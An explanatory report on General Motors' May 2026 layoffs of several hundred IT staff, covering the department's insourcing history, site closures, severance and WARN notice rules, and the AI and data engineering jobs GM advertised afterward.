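# General Motors' May 2026 IT layoffs and its hiring of AI specialists

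## What is GM's IT department, and how was it built?

On 11 May 2026 General Motors (GM), the Detroit company that makes Chevrolet, Buick, GMC and Cadillac vehicles, began laying off salaried staff in its information technology (IT) department. Bloomberg's *GM to Cut Hundreds of White Collar Workers in IT Overhaul* (2026) put the number at about 500 to 600, citing people who asked not to be named. GM confirmed that it was eliminating jobs but gave no figure. GM was still recruiting IT staff, and The Autopian's *General Motors Is 'Transforming' Its IT Department* counted 83 open positions worldwide on its careers site.

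GM's salaried employees are its office, engineering and management workers, as opposed to its hourly factory workers. GM had around 68,000 salaried employees at the end of 2025, including 47,000 in the United States, according to CBT News, so the cuts affected less than 1% of them. The IT department lost a much larger share of its staff. GM had built that department only about fourteen years earlier, to replace the outside firms it had long paid to do the work.

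### What corporate IT does at a carmaker

GM's IT department runs the systems the company needs to operate. General Motors' *Georgia IT Innovation Center*, a page about one of its regional IT offices, lists web technologies, end-user applications, dealer and factory systems, and vehicle technology. The earlier jobs of two people who went on to head the department show other areas of its work. Stacy Lynett had managed Workday, GM's personnel software, as well as the legal and communications staffs' systems and the company's SAP software, which large firms use for tasks such as accounting and purchasing. Fred Killeen had been in charge of information security. By the time Killeen retired as head, the job covered IT operations in 27 countries, according to Oakland University's *Fred Killeen*.

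GM's IT work ranges from routine support to work close to engineering. Randy Mott, GM's chief information officer from 2012 to 2021, gave examples in an interview with the journalist Doron Levin for *For GM, software is a savior* (2013). Some staff reset colleagues' passwords, while others were building simulation tools so that engineers could test a car's aerodynamics on a computer and rely less on the wind tunnel. The department's work also included an iPad app that dealers' salespeople could use to go through stock, options and payment plans with customers.

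Vehicle software, as distinct from IT, is the code that runs in GM's cars and the online services connected to them. GM's announcement that the engineer Dave Richardson would lead this work, *GM promotes Baris Cetinok and Dave Richardson to lead software and services* (2024), describes the field as embedded platforms (the software built into the car's computers), digital products, commercial solutions and driver assistance. Customers use this software directly, and a fault in it can stop GM from selling cars. In December 2023 GM halted sales of the electric Chevrolet Blazer after numerous reports of software glitches, and it lifted the order the following March, WardsAuto reported. A fault in a payroll or factory system can be just as expensive, but GM's employees are the first to notice it.

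GM has drawn the line in much the same place. *GM Restructures Global IT to Drive Revenue Growth* (General Motors, 2021) describes the back-office group's concern as "how software enables the business" and says that in the customer group "software is the business". The two areas overlap, though, since GM's own list of what an IT office does includes "vehicle technology", and crash simulation serves the car as much as the company. Some work that sounds like IT has also been outside the department. Until October 2025, the enterprise data and analytics teams reported to Alan Wexler, the head of strategy, as General Motors (2025) noted when he retired. A data or AI job at GM is therefore not necessarily in the IT department, which matters when comparing the May layoffs with the company's vacancies.

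GM has worked with both generative AI and AI agents. Generative AI models produce text, images or computer code on request. An AI agent uses such a model and software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. A carmaker's IT department has a lot of old code, and CDO Magazine has described how Jon Francis, GM's chief data and analytics officer, was using generative AI to modernize such code and putting agents on factory floors.

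### Bringing the work in-house

For roughly three decades before 2012, GM left most of its IT to contractors. Outside firms did about 90% of the work, by Mott's account. Vendors also controlled many of GM's 23 data centers.

Two embarrassments preceded the change. During the insolvency that led to GM's bankruptcy in 2009, government officials were dismayed to find that GM's systems for reporting and analyzing financial data barely seemed to work. In 2011, a crucial GM computer broke down. Dan Akerson, the chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that he was appalled by the failure and shocked to learn how much responsibility GM had handed to vendors. Levin (2013), in *General Motors wants to be the ‘$150 billion startup’*, attributed Mott's hiring in February 2012 largely to that breakdown.

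Mott had spent 22 years at Walmart, where he helped build the supply chain system that made the retailer known for logistics, and then five at Dell. In a 2011 shake-up he lost his job at Hewlett-Packard, one of GM's main IT contractors. In July 2012 he announced that GM would insource its IT, moving work from outside contractors to its own employees. The aim was to reverse the existing split, so that employees did about 90% of the work. Akerson gave him authority to drop most of the vendors and spend hundreds of millions of dollars on new infrastructure. GM kept buying technology from firms such as IBM and Teradata but stopped relying on outsiders to write and run most of its systems.

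The department grew from fewer than 1,500 employees when Mott arrived to 5,900 by June 2013. More than 2,500 of them were hired from Hewlett-Packard, so a good part of the early insourcing consisted of moving a contractor's staff onto GM's payroll. The department had 10,000 employees by 2015, according to Ballentine's (2025) Detroit News report, *GM lays off 325 workers in closure of Georgia tech center*. Mott was already describing the 90% reversal as done in June 2013, which was probably premature, since the staff grew by about 4,000 more over the next two years.

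To house these people, GM opened four regional IT offices, which it called innovation centers, near universities with strong computing departments. They were in Austin, Texas; Warren, Michigan, outside Detroit; Roswell, Georgia, outside Atlanta; and Chandler, Arizona, outside Phoenix. Roswell was the third that GM announced, and its terms are the best documented. The Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *General Motors to create 1,000 jobs in Roswell* (2013) announced about 1,000 new jobs over three to five years and a $26 million investment, in a former UPS building of 228,000 square feet. GM planned to recruit software developers, project managers, database experts and business analysts, some experienced and some straight from college. Chandler opened in 2014 and eventually employed more than 1,000 people. Across the four sites, GM was hiring graduates from 40 universities, including Georgia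 Tech, Michigan State and the University of Texas.

Mott expected GM's own staff to be cheaper than contractors, although firms usually outsource to save money. His reasoning had less to do with wages than with what GM's IT spending bought. About 75% of GM's IT effort went to day-to-day business functions and 25% to anything new, and he wanted to reverse those shares. He thought much of the routine work existed because GM's systems were too fragmented. Only 30% to 35% of its applications were in use worldwide, so a slightly different process in one region meant another piece of software to maintain. He wanted to raise that share to 80%. Consolidating 23 data centers into two, both owned by GM, was part of the same effort to simplify, as was automation. For example, an online tool took over password resets, so GM could spend that money on new software.

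Mott also wanted IT to move at the pace of the business, "not the other way around", and he thought developers inside the company could follow its priorities more closely than a vendor could. He gave the example of Mary Barra, then head of product development and later chief executive, setting out her needs for the coming year and IT planning its work around them. He added that rivals outsourced far less than GM had.

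This reasoning comes from Mott, who ran the program, about a year after it began. It is hard to check whether GM's IT became cheaper, because he would not say what the company spent on it. Outside estimates in 2013 ranged from $3 billion to $4.5 billion a year, too wide a range to show a saving of any plausible size. The program certainly replaced payments to contractors with salaries for GM's own staff. A company can reduce the IT work it buys from a vendor by letting a contract lapse, but once it has hired 10,000 people to do the work, it has to lay some of them off, move them or wait for them to leave.

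### From four centers to two

GM split its single large IT department in two eight days after Mott's retirement was announced on 2 November 2021. Killeen took over Global IT, which kept the back-office systems that support the business, as chief information officer. Lynett took charge of a new and growing group, Digital Business Software, which was to write software products for customers and support customer and dealer systems. GM tied the split to a target of $20 billion to $25 billion a year in revenue from software-enabled services by 2030. Global IT had no revenue target. Two months before the split, GM had unveiled Ultifi, a platform for sending new features and apps to cars over the air, and Computer Weekly's *General Motors restructures IT to develop $25bn software business* treated Digital Business Software as the next phase of the same plan.

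In February 2022 GM said it would expand the Chandler center by several hundred people with software expertise. The next year it announced that it would close the center's IT operation, which the city's economic development director said came as a surprise. CIO Dive reported that the company's WARN notice, the advance warning that US federal law requires before certain mass layoffs and site closures, covered 936 employees. GM spokesman Kevin Kelly said the company was aligning its "Innovation Center footprint and IT resources", and called the site redundant given the three others. Those affected could apply for other openings at GM. Employees working on software-defined vehicles, whose features depend largely on code that the maker can update, kept their jobs in Arizona, a clear sign that GM gave vehicle software priority over back-office IT.

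Roswell followed on 27 October 2025, when GM laid off 325 of about 900 employees there and said it would close the center by the end of the year. *GM’s metro Atlanta tech center will close, costing 350 jobs. Here’s why* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025), whose headline rounds the number up, reports that almost all the layoffs fell on IT and support roles. GM planned to offer some of the remaining 575 or so employees a transfer or a remote position, depending on their skills, and to keep others on staff until mid-2026. It was therefore still winding down Roswell when it began the May cuts.

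GM again gave geography as its reason for closing Roswell, saying it was "unifying our technical teams in targeted hubs for better collaboration". Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator from Georgia, blamed President Trump's tariffs and the law that had ended tax credits for electric cars, but Kelly replied that the trade environment had played no part. In reporting the layoffs, Ballentine placed them within a wider trend of IT job losses as AI advances, though Kelly's statement does not mention AI. Gathering people in hubs would explain closing a building and moving staff to Texas or Michigan, but not why GM dismissed 325 of them while offering remote work to others. GM's remark that offers would depend on skills is more informative on that point.

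After the Roswell center closed, the only innovation centers left were in Austin and Warren. The department's remaining headcount is uncertain because Kelly declined in October 2025 to give a number, "for competitive reasons". The Next Web's *GM is firing 600 IT workers and hiring AI engineers* put the May 2026 cuts at more than 10% of the IT department. If 600 people were more than a tenth, the department had fewer than 6,000 before the layoffs, which would take it back to about its size in mid-2013.

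The known layoffs, at Chandler and Roswell, total about 1,260 and explain only part of the drop of at least 4,000 from 10,000. Some of the remaining difference may be people who changed departments without leaving GM, since the 2021 split moved part of the old IT staff into the customer group. The 2015 and 2026 figures may also count different jobs, and GM could have left some positions unfilled after people resigned. Without a current total from GM, outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed, so the whole decline should not be attributed to layoffs.

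### Who ran the department

Mott had been an executive vice president and a member of GM's senior leadership team, responsible for all IT assets, and he reported to Barra, the chief executive, according to DBusiness. Killeen also reported to her. The customer side ranked lower in the hierarchy. Lynett reported to the chief digital officer, Edward Kummer, who reported to GM's president, Mark Reuss, according to General Motors' *GM Names Edward Kummer as Chief Digital Officer* (2021).

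That arrangement lasted about eighteen months. Killeen, who had joined GM in 2001, retired after 21 years, and by May 2023 Lynett was vice president for information and digital technology. That month GM hired Mike Abbott, an engineering executive from Apple's cloud services, and put three groups under him: Lynett's, the vehicle software team and Kummer's digital business (General Motors, *GM names Mike Abbott executive VP for software*, 2023). Abbott reported directly to Barra (Brook-Jones, 2023), so the head of IT was now one level further from the chief executive than Mott and Killeen had been.

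Abbott left in March 2024 for health reasons. Kummer resigned about two weeks later, and GM began splitting the digital services team among other parts of the company. When Richardson and Baris Cetinok, a former Apple product manager, took over Abbott's organization that June, Richardson became responsible for "all of software engineering". The examples in GM's announcement did not include corporate IT, so it is unclear whether Abbott's successors kept the department. General Motors' undated *Leadership Team* list names twenty corporate officers, including a chief tax officer but no chief information officer. The list must predate Wexler's departure in October 2025 because he is still on it.

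The head of the IT department in May 2026 could not be identified, nor could the person they reported to. The most recent head found was Lynett, in a record from three years before the layoffs.

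## What happened on 11 May 2026, and who lost their jobs?

On the morning of Monday 11 May, GM managers began telling IT staff that they were losing their jobs, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. When Bloomberg asked, GM confirmed that it was eliminating some jobs, and Bloomberg had published the story by 12:46 p.m. Detroit time. Charniga's (2026) Detroit Free Press report, *GM laying off hundreds of IT workers globally*, followed at 2:23 p.m. with a few more details from GM spokesman Kevin Kelly. In CNBC's *Laid-off GM employees tell of ominous email, severance and role of AI*, published on Tuesday afternoon, two dismissed employees described how GM had let them go.

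GM sent reporters a three-sentence statement, which The Autopian printed in full. The company said it was "transforming its Information Technology organization to better position the company for the future". To that end, it had decided to "eliminate certain roles globally", a decision it called difficult. It thanked the employees who were losing their jobs and promised to support them.

GM confirmed in its statement that it cut IT jobs in more than one country. It did not say how many jobs it cut, which ones or where, and "transforming" could describe almost any reason for the cuts. It did not mention AI, skills or cost.

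### What GM confirmed

The count of 500 to 600 comes mainly from Bloomberg's unnamed sources and an unnamed person at GM who discussed details with CNBC that the company had not made public. The two outlets may have spoken to the same person, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. However, Charniga reported that GM itself had confirmed the range on 11 May.

Other coverage from those two days casts doubt on that. GM gave The Autopian no number. Mishra (2026) reported in the trade publication Just Auto that GM had acknowledged the layoffs without confirming how many people were losing their jobs. CNBC was still relying on its unnamed source a day later, which would have been unnecessary if GM had put the figure on record. Charniga may have meant only that GM confirmed the layoffs, and taken the range from Bloomberg, whose report the article credits. Or Kelly may have confirmed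 the range only to the Free Press. It is safer to attribute the number to unnamed people and add that the Free Press reported it as confirmed. The range is probably about right, since GM answered questions from several outlets that printed it and none of them reported an objection.

GM confirmed to the Free Press that the layoffs affected the Global Technical Center in Warren, its main engineering campus, but would not confirm other locations or say how many of the jobs were in Michigan. CNBC's source at GM said that the cuts fell largely on IT roles in Austin and Warren. Quartz (2026) and Mishra repeated this and credited CNBC, so their articles are not independent confirmation. The claim about Austin is plausible because Austin and Warren were the only two innovation centers that GM was keeping. GM gave no breakdown by country, and none of these reports names a country outside the United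 States where people lost their jobs.

GM's emailed statement also did not mention "different skills" as a reason for the cuts. The attribution of that explanation to GM comes from the Free Press, where Charniga wrote that, according to the company, it was reorganizing around different skills and reducing overlap. CNBC asked GM for more on its reasoning but received nothing beyond the emailed statement. Bloomberg described the aims as trimming costs and making room for staff with other technical skills.

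### How GM dismissed people, and whom

Two former GM employees gave CNBC similar accounts. They received an email about a 15-minute online meeting at an odd time. There they heard a scripted message from human resources, and their jobs ended with the call. "No appreciation or empathy. No questions. Nothing," said one of them, a data analyst who had worked at GM for more than ten years. The other was a veteran programmer and data scientist. Both asked CNBC not to name them because they feared repercussions or harm to their job prospects.

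Given the script, many others probably sat through a similar meeting, though two interviews are not enough to establish how GM treated more than 500 people. More than a dozen Reddit users described losing their jobs at GM or hearing of others who had, and The Autopian inferred from their posts that the layoffs were a surprise. Those posts are weaker evidence than the interviews because anyone on Reddit can claim to work for GM.

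CNBC's interviewees, a data analyst and a data scientist, are also the best evidence of what work the dismissed staff did. Their jobs were close to fields in which GM was still recruiting. Both said that GM had recently restructured their units and had been encouraging them to use AI more. Their cases show that GM did not confine the cuts to routine support, such as help-desk jobs, but they do not show how common such cases were.

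CNBC's unnamed sources said the layoffs affected employees with a wide range of seniority, which could mean rank, years of service or both. GM has not published the job titles, pay grades or ages of the people it dismissed, or said how many were managers. The public evidence therefore does not support claims that GM mainly dismissed older programmers, support staff or people who lacked AI skills, and the data scientist had spent months learning to use AI at work.

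### How large was the cut?

GM cut between 0.7% and 0.9% of its roughly 68,000 salaried employees. Even if all the jobs had been in the United States, the cuts would have affected only 1.1% to 1.3% of its salaried staff there.

The share of the IT department laid off is much less certain. The Next Web gave no source for its figure of more than 10%. The figure seems to have come from TechCrunch, another technology news site, but how TechCrunch arrived at it is unclear. CNBC and Quartz left the figure out of their reports. GM had not disclosed the department's headcount, so calculating the percentage required either a total from someone inside the company or an estimate.

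If the figure is correct, it sets an upper limit on the size of the department, which depends on how many jobs GM cut.

| Jobs cut | Share of GM's salaried staff | IT department before the cuts | IT department after the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7% | fewer than 5,000 | fewer than 4,500 |
| 600 | 0.9% | fewer than 6,000 | fewer than 5,400 |

The calculation gives no lower limit for the department's size. If "more than 10%" meant 15%, the department would have had only about 3,300 to 4,000 people before the cuts. Journalists usually use the phrase for something slightly over 10%, so 4,000 to 6,000 is a reasonable guess.

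The percentage may also be too high for two other reasons. CNBC's source said the cuts were largely in IT roles, so some of the 500 to 600 people may have worked elsewhere in GM. The calculation may also compare worldwide layoffs with a headcount for the United States alone. If the percentage is accurate, GM cut IT jobs at more than eleven times the rate for its salaried staff as a whole.

### What GM offered the people it dismissed

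GM told The Autopian that severance would depend on length of service. CNBC saw an overview of the GM Severance Program that the company sent to the employees it was dismissing. GM offered two months' pay to people with one to four years of service, four months to those with eight years, and six months to those with 12 or more. CNBC did not give the amounts for the years in between.

The scale works out at half a month's pay per year of service for employees with four, eight or 12 years. Recent hires could get more per year, since they qualified for up to two months' pay after one year. Those who had stayed well beyond 12 years would get less per year. An employee of 24 years would get the same six months' pay as one of 12, which is a quarter of a month per year.

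Anyone hired during the IT department's insourcing drive of 2012 and 2013 who was still at GM in May 2026 had already reached the severance cap, so more years of service would not have increased their severance.

GM also offered a lump sum of $2,000 to $6,000 toward health care, which is significant because many Americans get their health insurance through their employer. It arranged career coaching and job-search help through LHH, a career services firm, and counseling through Lyra, a mental health company. But employees forfeited unused vacation and sick time except where state law forbade it. Someone who forfeited three weeks of vacation lost the equivalent of about a third of the minimum severance.

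To receive any of these benefits, employees had to sign a release agreement, in which an employee typically gives up the right to bring legal claims against the employer. They also had to return any company vehicle and equipment. CNBC did not report the terms of the release, so it is not known whether GM restricted what former employees could say about the company. Even without such a restriction, the risk of losing up to six months' pay would be a good reason for caution, and may help explain why the public accounts are so few and all anonymous.

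### When an employer must give notice

A WARN notice could have shown how many jobs GM cut at a particular site. The WARN Act requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of certain closures and mass layoffs to the workers or their representatives, the state and the local government, according to the Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity. The U.S. Department of Labor says the law protects salaried employees and managers as well as hourly workers, so GM's cuts were not exempt simply because they were office jobs.

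What decides the matter is how many people lose their jobs at a single site. An employer must give notice if it does any of the following:

- closes a site, or an operating unit within it, and lays off at least 50 full-time workers there;
- lays off 500 or more full-time workers at one site;
- lays off 50 to 499 full-time workers at one site, if they make up at least 33% of the full-time workers there.

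Michigan's summary describes the 33% as a share of the employer's workforce, which could mean the whole company, but the federal guide bases it on the number of workers at the site.

GM would have reached the 500-job threshold only if at least 500 of the people it laid off worked at the same site. That would be five in six of them if it laid off 600 people, and all of them if it laid off 500, which does not fit with cuts spread across Austin, Warren and other countries.

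The 33% rule depends on how many people work at the site. A layoff of fewer than 500 people can reach a third of the workforce only at a site with about 1,500 employees or fewer, and the Warren campus has far more. Austin is harder to judge because GM has not said how many people work there. A cut of 300 jobs in Austin, for example, would have required notice under this rule only if the office had about 900 employees or fewer.

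Separate groups of job losses at a site within 90 days count together toward the thresholds, unless the employer can show that they had separate causes, according to the State of Oregon's *Business Closing* page. GM had dismissed about 200 computer-aided design engineers in Warren the previous October, but that was too early to be counted with the May layoffs.

It is less clear whether GM owed notice under the rule on operating units. The J. J. Keller Compliance Network defines an operating unit as a distinct product, operation or work function at a site, and says that whether a team qualifies depends partly on how the company organizes itself. If GM had disbanded an entire IT team of 50 people in Austin, it might have owed them notice even if it cut no one else in the office. Outsiders cannot rule this out without knowing which teams lost people.

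### The Texas and Michigan records

The available lists of layoff notices in Texas and Michigan contain no GM filing that matches the May layoffs. WARNTracker's *Get General Motors layoff data*, which compiles notices from many states, had 65 entries for GM on 25 May 2026, the latest filed in November 2025.

WARN Firehose's *WARN Act Layoffs in Travis County, Texas* covers the county that contains most of Austin. By mid-September it listed seven notices for 2026, covering 788 workers, and none was from GM. Confirming that GM filed nothing anywhere in Texas would require checking the official list, which the Texas Workforce Commission publishes as a spreadsheet.

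The evidence for Michigan is more detailed. According to *Interactive tracking for Michigan layoffs*, from the employment researchers at the Upjohn Institute, seven companies filed layoff notices in the state in the second quarter of 2026, covering 1,677 jobs. The institute named six of them, which accounted for 1,583 jobs, and GM was not among them. The seventh company, with the remaining 94 jobs, is unlikely to be GM at Warren, because the institute appears to have named every company that filed in the three Detroit-area counties, one of which includes Warren. The institute's third-quarter update mentioned GM only in connection with 350 workers whom the company was due to lay off while it refitted factories in Lansing.

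Even the state's website might not settle the question. The Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity says it posts notices on its page *Notices of Layoffs and Closures* as a courtesy, and tells readers to file a freedom of information request for any not listed there.

The notice is most likely missing because GM did not cross the threshold at any one site. In Warren, WARNTracker lists GM notices for 634 jobs in August 2024 and 507 that November, both above the 500-job threshold, but none for the 200 or so engineers whom GM dismissed in October 2025. GM did file a notice for 400 jobs there in March 2023, but it may have had to count those jobs together with other layoffs, or it may have filed by choice, as Michigan allows. Since GM can evidently lay off a few hundred people in Warren without a notice appearing on these lists, the missing notice is no reason to think that GM cut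 fewer jobs than Bloomberg reported, or that it broke the law.

If GM complied and the lists are complete, it cut fewer than 500 jobs in Warren and, in Austin, either fewer than 50 jobs or less than a third of the workforce. The filings don't give more exact figures. When GM closed its Chandler and Roswell IT offices, the 50-job threshold for closures applied, and its notices gave exact totals. In May 2026 GM kept both of its remaining centers open, so it could dismiss hundreds of people without giving 60 days' warning or publishing a count.

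## Whom was GM trying to hire?

GM did not announce how many people it planned to hire after the layoffs, or for which jobs. The most detailed account of whom it wanted comes from an unnamed source who gave TechCrunch a list of skills: AI-native development, data engineering and analytics, cloud engineering, agent and model development, prompt engineering and new AI workflows. Some of these are whole jobs, and others are techniques an engineer might use within a job. GM's job advertisements from 2026 show how the company combined these skills into jobs, what experience it wanted and what it offered to pay.

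### The skills on the list

AI-native development means building software with AI models as a core part of the product or of the way programmers write it. A programmer who works this way describes a change to a coding tool, reads the code it returns, tests it and asks for corrections. At a carmaker, a programmer might use the tool to update an old program that schedules deliveries of seats to an assembly line. General Motors' *Senior Data Engineer* ad for a job in AI agents and automation requires hands-on experience with tools such as Cursor, Claude and GitHub Copilot. GM also wants the engineer to use them for testing, documentation and troubleshooting. Programmers who work this way spend less time typing code than traditional programmers do, and more time specifying and checking it. They still need most of the same knowledge, because someone who could not have written the seat program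 will struggle to notice that the new version schedules the seats in the wrong order.

Data engineers build the systems that collect, clean and deliver data for analysis or for AI models. General Motors advertised for a *Senior Data Engineer* in its customer care and aftersales business. The engineer would work with warranty claims and repair orders so that GM can find out, for example, where repeat repairs are most frequent and which parts shortages delay service most. To track repeat repairs, the engineer might build a pipeline, a chain of programs that runs whenever new data arrives. It would copy the latest claims, correct inconsistent part numbers, match each record to a vehicle and publish a table. The engineer would also have to investigate missing data, such as a morning with no repairs recorded in Ohio. A data analyst would then use the table to work out which repairs recur and explain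 the pattern to managers.

IT departments did both kinds of work long before generative AI. In the aftersales ad, GM asks for expertise in SQL, a database query language from the 1970s. The newer requirements are cloud platforms such as Databricks, which process very large amounts of data, and tools that handle data continuously instead of in overnight batches. GM still uses older systems, though. Its *Data Engineer* ad covers both Databricks and DataStage, a much older IBM product for moving data between systems, and its *Senior Data Engineer* ad for connected-vehicle services has the same mixture. Someone who had spent years maintaining GM's older pipelines would have useful experience for either job.

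Cloud engineers run software on computers that their employer rents from a firm such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon. In a 2024 ad for programmers, General Motors still described a huge private installation of VMware, software that divides a company's own servers into many virtual ones. In its 2026 ad for a *Senior AI Software Engineer*, the company wanted someone to move office processes from Microsoft 365 to Google's cloud and build services that start in response to an event. For instance, when a dealer orders a part, a small program could check the stock, reserve the part and shut down. Traditional infrastructure staff already understand networks, access permissions and recovery from failures, but they would have to learn Google's tools and watch the bill, since a badly designed service can cost money every time it runs.

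Agent development is further from traditional IT. General Motors advertised for an *AI Agent Engineer* to build agents that help its own employees, by connecting language models to systems such as support-ticket software and company documents. A similar agent could help dealers. If a dealer asked why a part was late, the agent would look up the order, check the warehouse records and draft a reply, or pass the question to a person if the records disagreed. The engineer would decide which systems the agent could use and what it could change in them, then test it on past queries with known answers.

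The biggest difference is in testing. A conventional program normally gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can mark it right or wrong. An agent may answer the same question well one day and badly the next, so the engineer has to measure how often it fails and keep measuring once people rely on it. GM therefore includes evaluation and monitoring among the duties. Connecting the agent to other company systems is ordinary programming.

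Developing models by training them on data is a more specialized job. For its office systems, GM mainly wanted people who could build on models that other companies had trained, such as Google's Gemini. The clearest signs of model development are in autonomous driving. General Motors' *Seattle, WA* careers page lists a vacancy for a principal machine-learning engineer in "embodied AI", or AI that controls a physical machine.

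Prompt engineering is writing and testing instructions for a language model. An engineer might instruct a model to sort mechanics' notes by type of fault, try it on several hundred old notes, and then add a rule to leave the category blank when a note is ambiguous. The Next Web wrote that GM was hiring "prompt specialists", but both AI engineering ads list prompt engineering as one of many requirements. An experienced programmer could probably learn it faster than any of the others, since programmers already specify tasks precisely and check the results.

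New AI workflows are business processes redesigned around AI. The Senior AI Software Engineer would take on whole processes, "rather than just building prompts or standalone agents", and would add steps where a person must approve a result. In a warranty process, for example, a model could compare each claim with GM's rules and send the doubtful ones to an employee. Companies automated claims and invoices well before language models, and GM counts workflow automation experience toward the years this job requires.

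### How close were the dismissed staff?

Five of the ads give enough detail for a comparison.

| Job | Location | Experience | Base pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Engineer | Austin, Warren | 3 to 7 years or more | not given |
| Senior AI Software Engineer | Austin, Warren, Mountain View | 10 years or more | $202,000 to $310,000 in California |
| Senior Data Engineer, aftersales | Austin | 5 years or more | $125,000 to $168,650 |
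| Senior Data Engineer, AI agents and automation | Austin, Warren | 5 years or more | $138,700 to $173,750 |
| Data Engineer | Austin, Warren, Mountain View | 5 years or more | $138,700 to $206,950 |

The Data Engineer pay range goes higher than those of the two senior data jobs, probably because of pay in Mountain View, in Silicon Valley. GM warned that its figures for the Senior AI Software Engineer might not apply outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

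None of these jobs is for a beginner. The Senior AI Software Engineer job requires at least ten years in software engineering, platform architecture or workflow automation. Companies have been building agents on language models for less than half that time, so GM was looking for someone who had spent most of their career in conventional IT and had recently started working with AI. The veteran programmer and data scientist whom GM dismissed, and who told CNBC that AI could make a programmer much more productive, roughly fits that description. But GM also required experience deploying agents and working in Google's cloud, and it is not known whether this person had either.

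The AI Agent Engineer job requires fewer years of experience, but applicants must have built applications that depend on language models. A programmer who had used AI only as a coding assistant would not qualify.

The aftersales job is the closest match for a data analyst with ten years at GM. The analyst would probably know SQL well and might know what the codes on a repair order mean, which an outsider would have to learn. They would be less likely to have built large pipelines in Python or Java, which GM also required. General Motors' *Senior Data Engineer* ad for vehicle telemetry, the data that cars send back to the company, is more explicit about the difference: "This is not a reporting role. This is not a dashboard role." Reports and dashboards are much of what a data analyst produces.

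Data engineering can also reduce analysts' work. In General Motors' *Senior Data Engineer* ad for shared vehicle data, the aim is to replace "duplicated analytical logic" with data products that many teams can use. For example, if five analysts had each written their own calculation of how fast a battery loses range, a data engineer would replace the five calculations with one. GM still expected to need analysts, and it wanted the aftersales engineer to build tools that would let them put their own SQL and Python into regular use.

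The dismissed data scientist also told CNBC that AI is of no use to someone who does not know the business. That is a fair point about work that depends on understanding warranty claims or factory schedules, though people who have just lost their jobs have reason to stress what they knew. GM's ad for the data job in AI agents and automation lists experience in manufacturing, supply chains or the car industry as an advantage, not a requirement. For that job, at least, GM was willing to teach a newcomer the car business but expected them to know data engineering already.

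### Was it a skills swap?

GM advertised far fewer IT jobs than it cut, although The Next Web called the cuts a "skills swap", which suggests roughly equal numbers of people leaving and arriving. Carscoops' *GM Is Laying Off Hundreds Of Its IT Staff* (2026) reported 78 open IT positions on GM's careers site, while CNBC reported roughly 80 and The Autopian 83. That is about one vacancy for every seven jobs cut if GM cut 600, or one for every six if it cut 500. Even if GM had filled every vacancy from outside and lost nobody else, it would have had about 420 to 520 fewer people than before.

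Some of the vacancies had little to do with rebuilding the IT department. Carscoops and CNBC noted that they included jobs in motorsports and autonomous vehicles. These jobs can require the same skills as IT jobs, as General Motors' *Sr. Data Engineer* ad for its motorsports business shows. GM's careers site also groups jobs by type of work. Its Seattle page lists a machine-learning job for the autonomous-driving testing platform under "Information Technology" and several "Vehicle AI" jobs under "Engineering". A count of IT vacancies therefore includes some jobs that probably belong to other departments and misses many of the company's AI jobs.

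Not all the IT vacancies were for AI specialists. GM was still recruiting for conventional systems over the summer. In its *Software Engineering Manager* ad, for example, it was looking for someone to run the software dealers use to order parts. None of the news reports gives the number of AI jobs among the 80 or so vacancies.

A snapshot of vacancies can also understate hiring, because it leaves out people GM has already hired and jobs it has yet to advertise, and one ad may be for several hires. How quickly GM fills its vacancies matters even more. If it always had 80 IT jobs open and took two months to fill each, it would hire 480 people in a year, almost as many as it dismissed. But if the department had 5,000 staff and 5% of them resigned or retired each year, 250 of those hires would only replace people who had left.

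The reference numbers on GM's ads suggest that turnover is high. General Motors' *Data Engineer* (2026) ad, posted on 6 February, is number 1,691 after the year. General Motors' *Senior Data Engineer* (2026) ad for autonomous vehicles, posted on 7 March, is number 4,398. The AI Agent Engineer ad is number 6,937, and the copy on the job site The Muse, General Motors' *AI Agent Engineer* (2026), gives a posting date of 14 April. If GM numbers its job requests in sequence, it opened more than 5,200 in about nine and a half weeks. An undated copy of General Motors' *Jobs* page shows only 821 vacancies across the whole company, and another copy from General Motors shows 765. Many of the numbers may belong to factory jobs, internal moves or cancelled requests, so they aren't a count of hires. But they do show that the vacancies visible on one day are a small part of those GM processes over time.

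A snapshot of job ads can also overstate hiring. Companies leave ads up after filling a job, withdraw vacancies when budgets change and advertise jobs that go to internal candidates. An internal move would have given the IT department a new specialist without adding anyone to GM's staff.

*GM puts out the help wanted sign for tech workers* (Hulett, 2020) reported that GM planned to hire 3,000 more technical workers by early 2021, and a spokesman said most would be at Warren. Without an equivalent figure for 2026, outsiders cannot test whether GM meant to replace most of the people it dismissed. The person at GM who spoke to CNBC linked the layoffs to the company's continuing recruitment of people with AI skills, but said AI was not the only reason. "Skills swap" probably describes part of what GM did fairly, but the available numbers fit a smaller department with some new specialists better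 than a one-for-one exchange.

### Hiring after May

GM was recruiting AI specialists both before and after the layoffs. It posted the AI Agent Engineer job almost four weeks before 11 May. The other four jobs in the table very probably opened after that date, judging by their ad numbers. GM's ad numbers rose by about 93 a day between the February and March ads, and by about 67 a day between March and April. At those rates, they would have reached the Data Engineer ad, number 12,597, between mid-June and early July. Reaching it by 11 May would have required more than twice the February-to-March rate.

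By the same calculation, GM opened the remaining three jobs between late July and the end of August. Their job numbers and that of a more senior post, advertised in General Motors' *Staff Data Engineer*, are all between 15,958 and 16,158, so GM probably opened the four jobs within about three days of each other. The staff job and the senior job in AI agents and automation are only two numbers apart and have the same locations, which suggests that one team was hiring at two levels.

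These ads are good evidence that GM still wanted data and AI engineers months after the layoffs, but they do not show how many it hired. GM has published no total for its AI hires since May, and none of the news reports reviewed gives one.

The new AI specialists may not all have joined the IT department. In late 2025, a GM spokesperson told CIO Dive that the company's AI team would report to manufacturing engineering and that GM was integrating AI into its business and product organizations. A machine-learning engineer who improves weld inspections, for example, might work for manufacturing rather than IT.

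Seattle is the clearest case of geographic expansion. GeekWire's *General Motors to open downtown Seattle office* (2026) reported in September that GM had about 200 remote workers in the region and would open a 43,000-square-foot office for them in early 2027, with room to recruit more. GM said the location would help it attract engineers in AI and machine learning. In December 2025, Ballentine's *GM seeks site for Seattle base, hires new software head* had put the number of GM developers in the area at roughly 100. The later figure may include people in human resources and marketing, who are also due to use the office, so the two figures don't establish that GM doubled its technical staff there.

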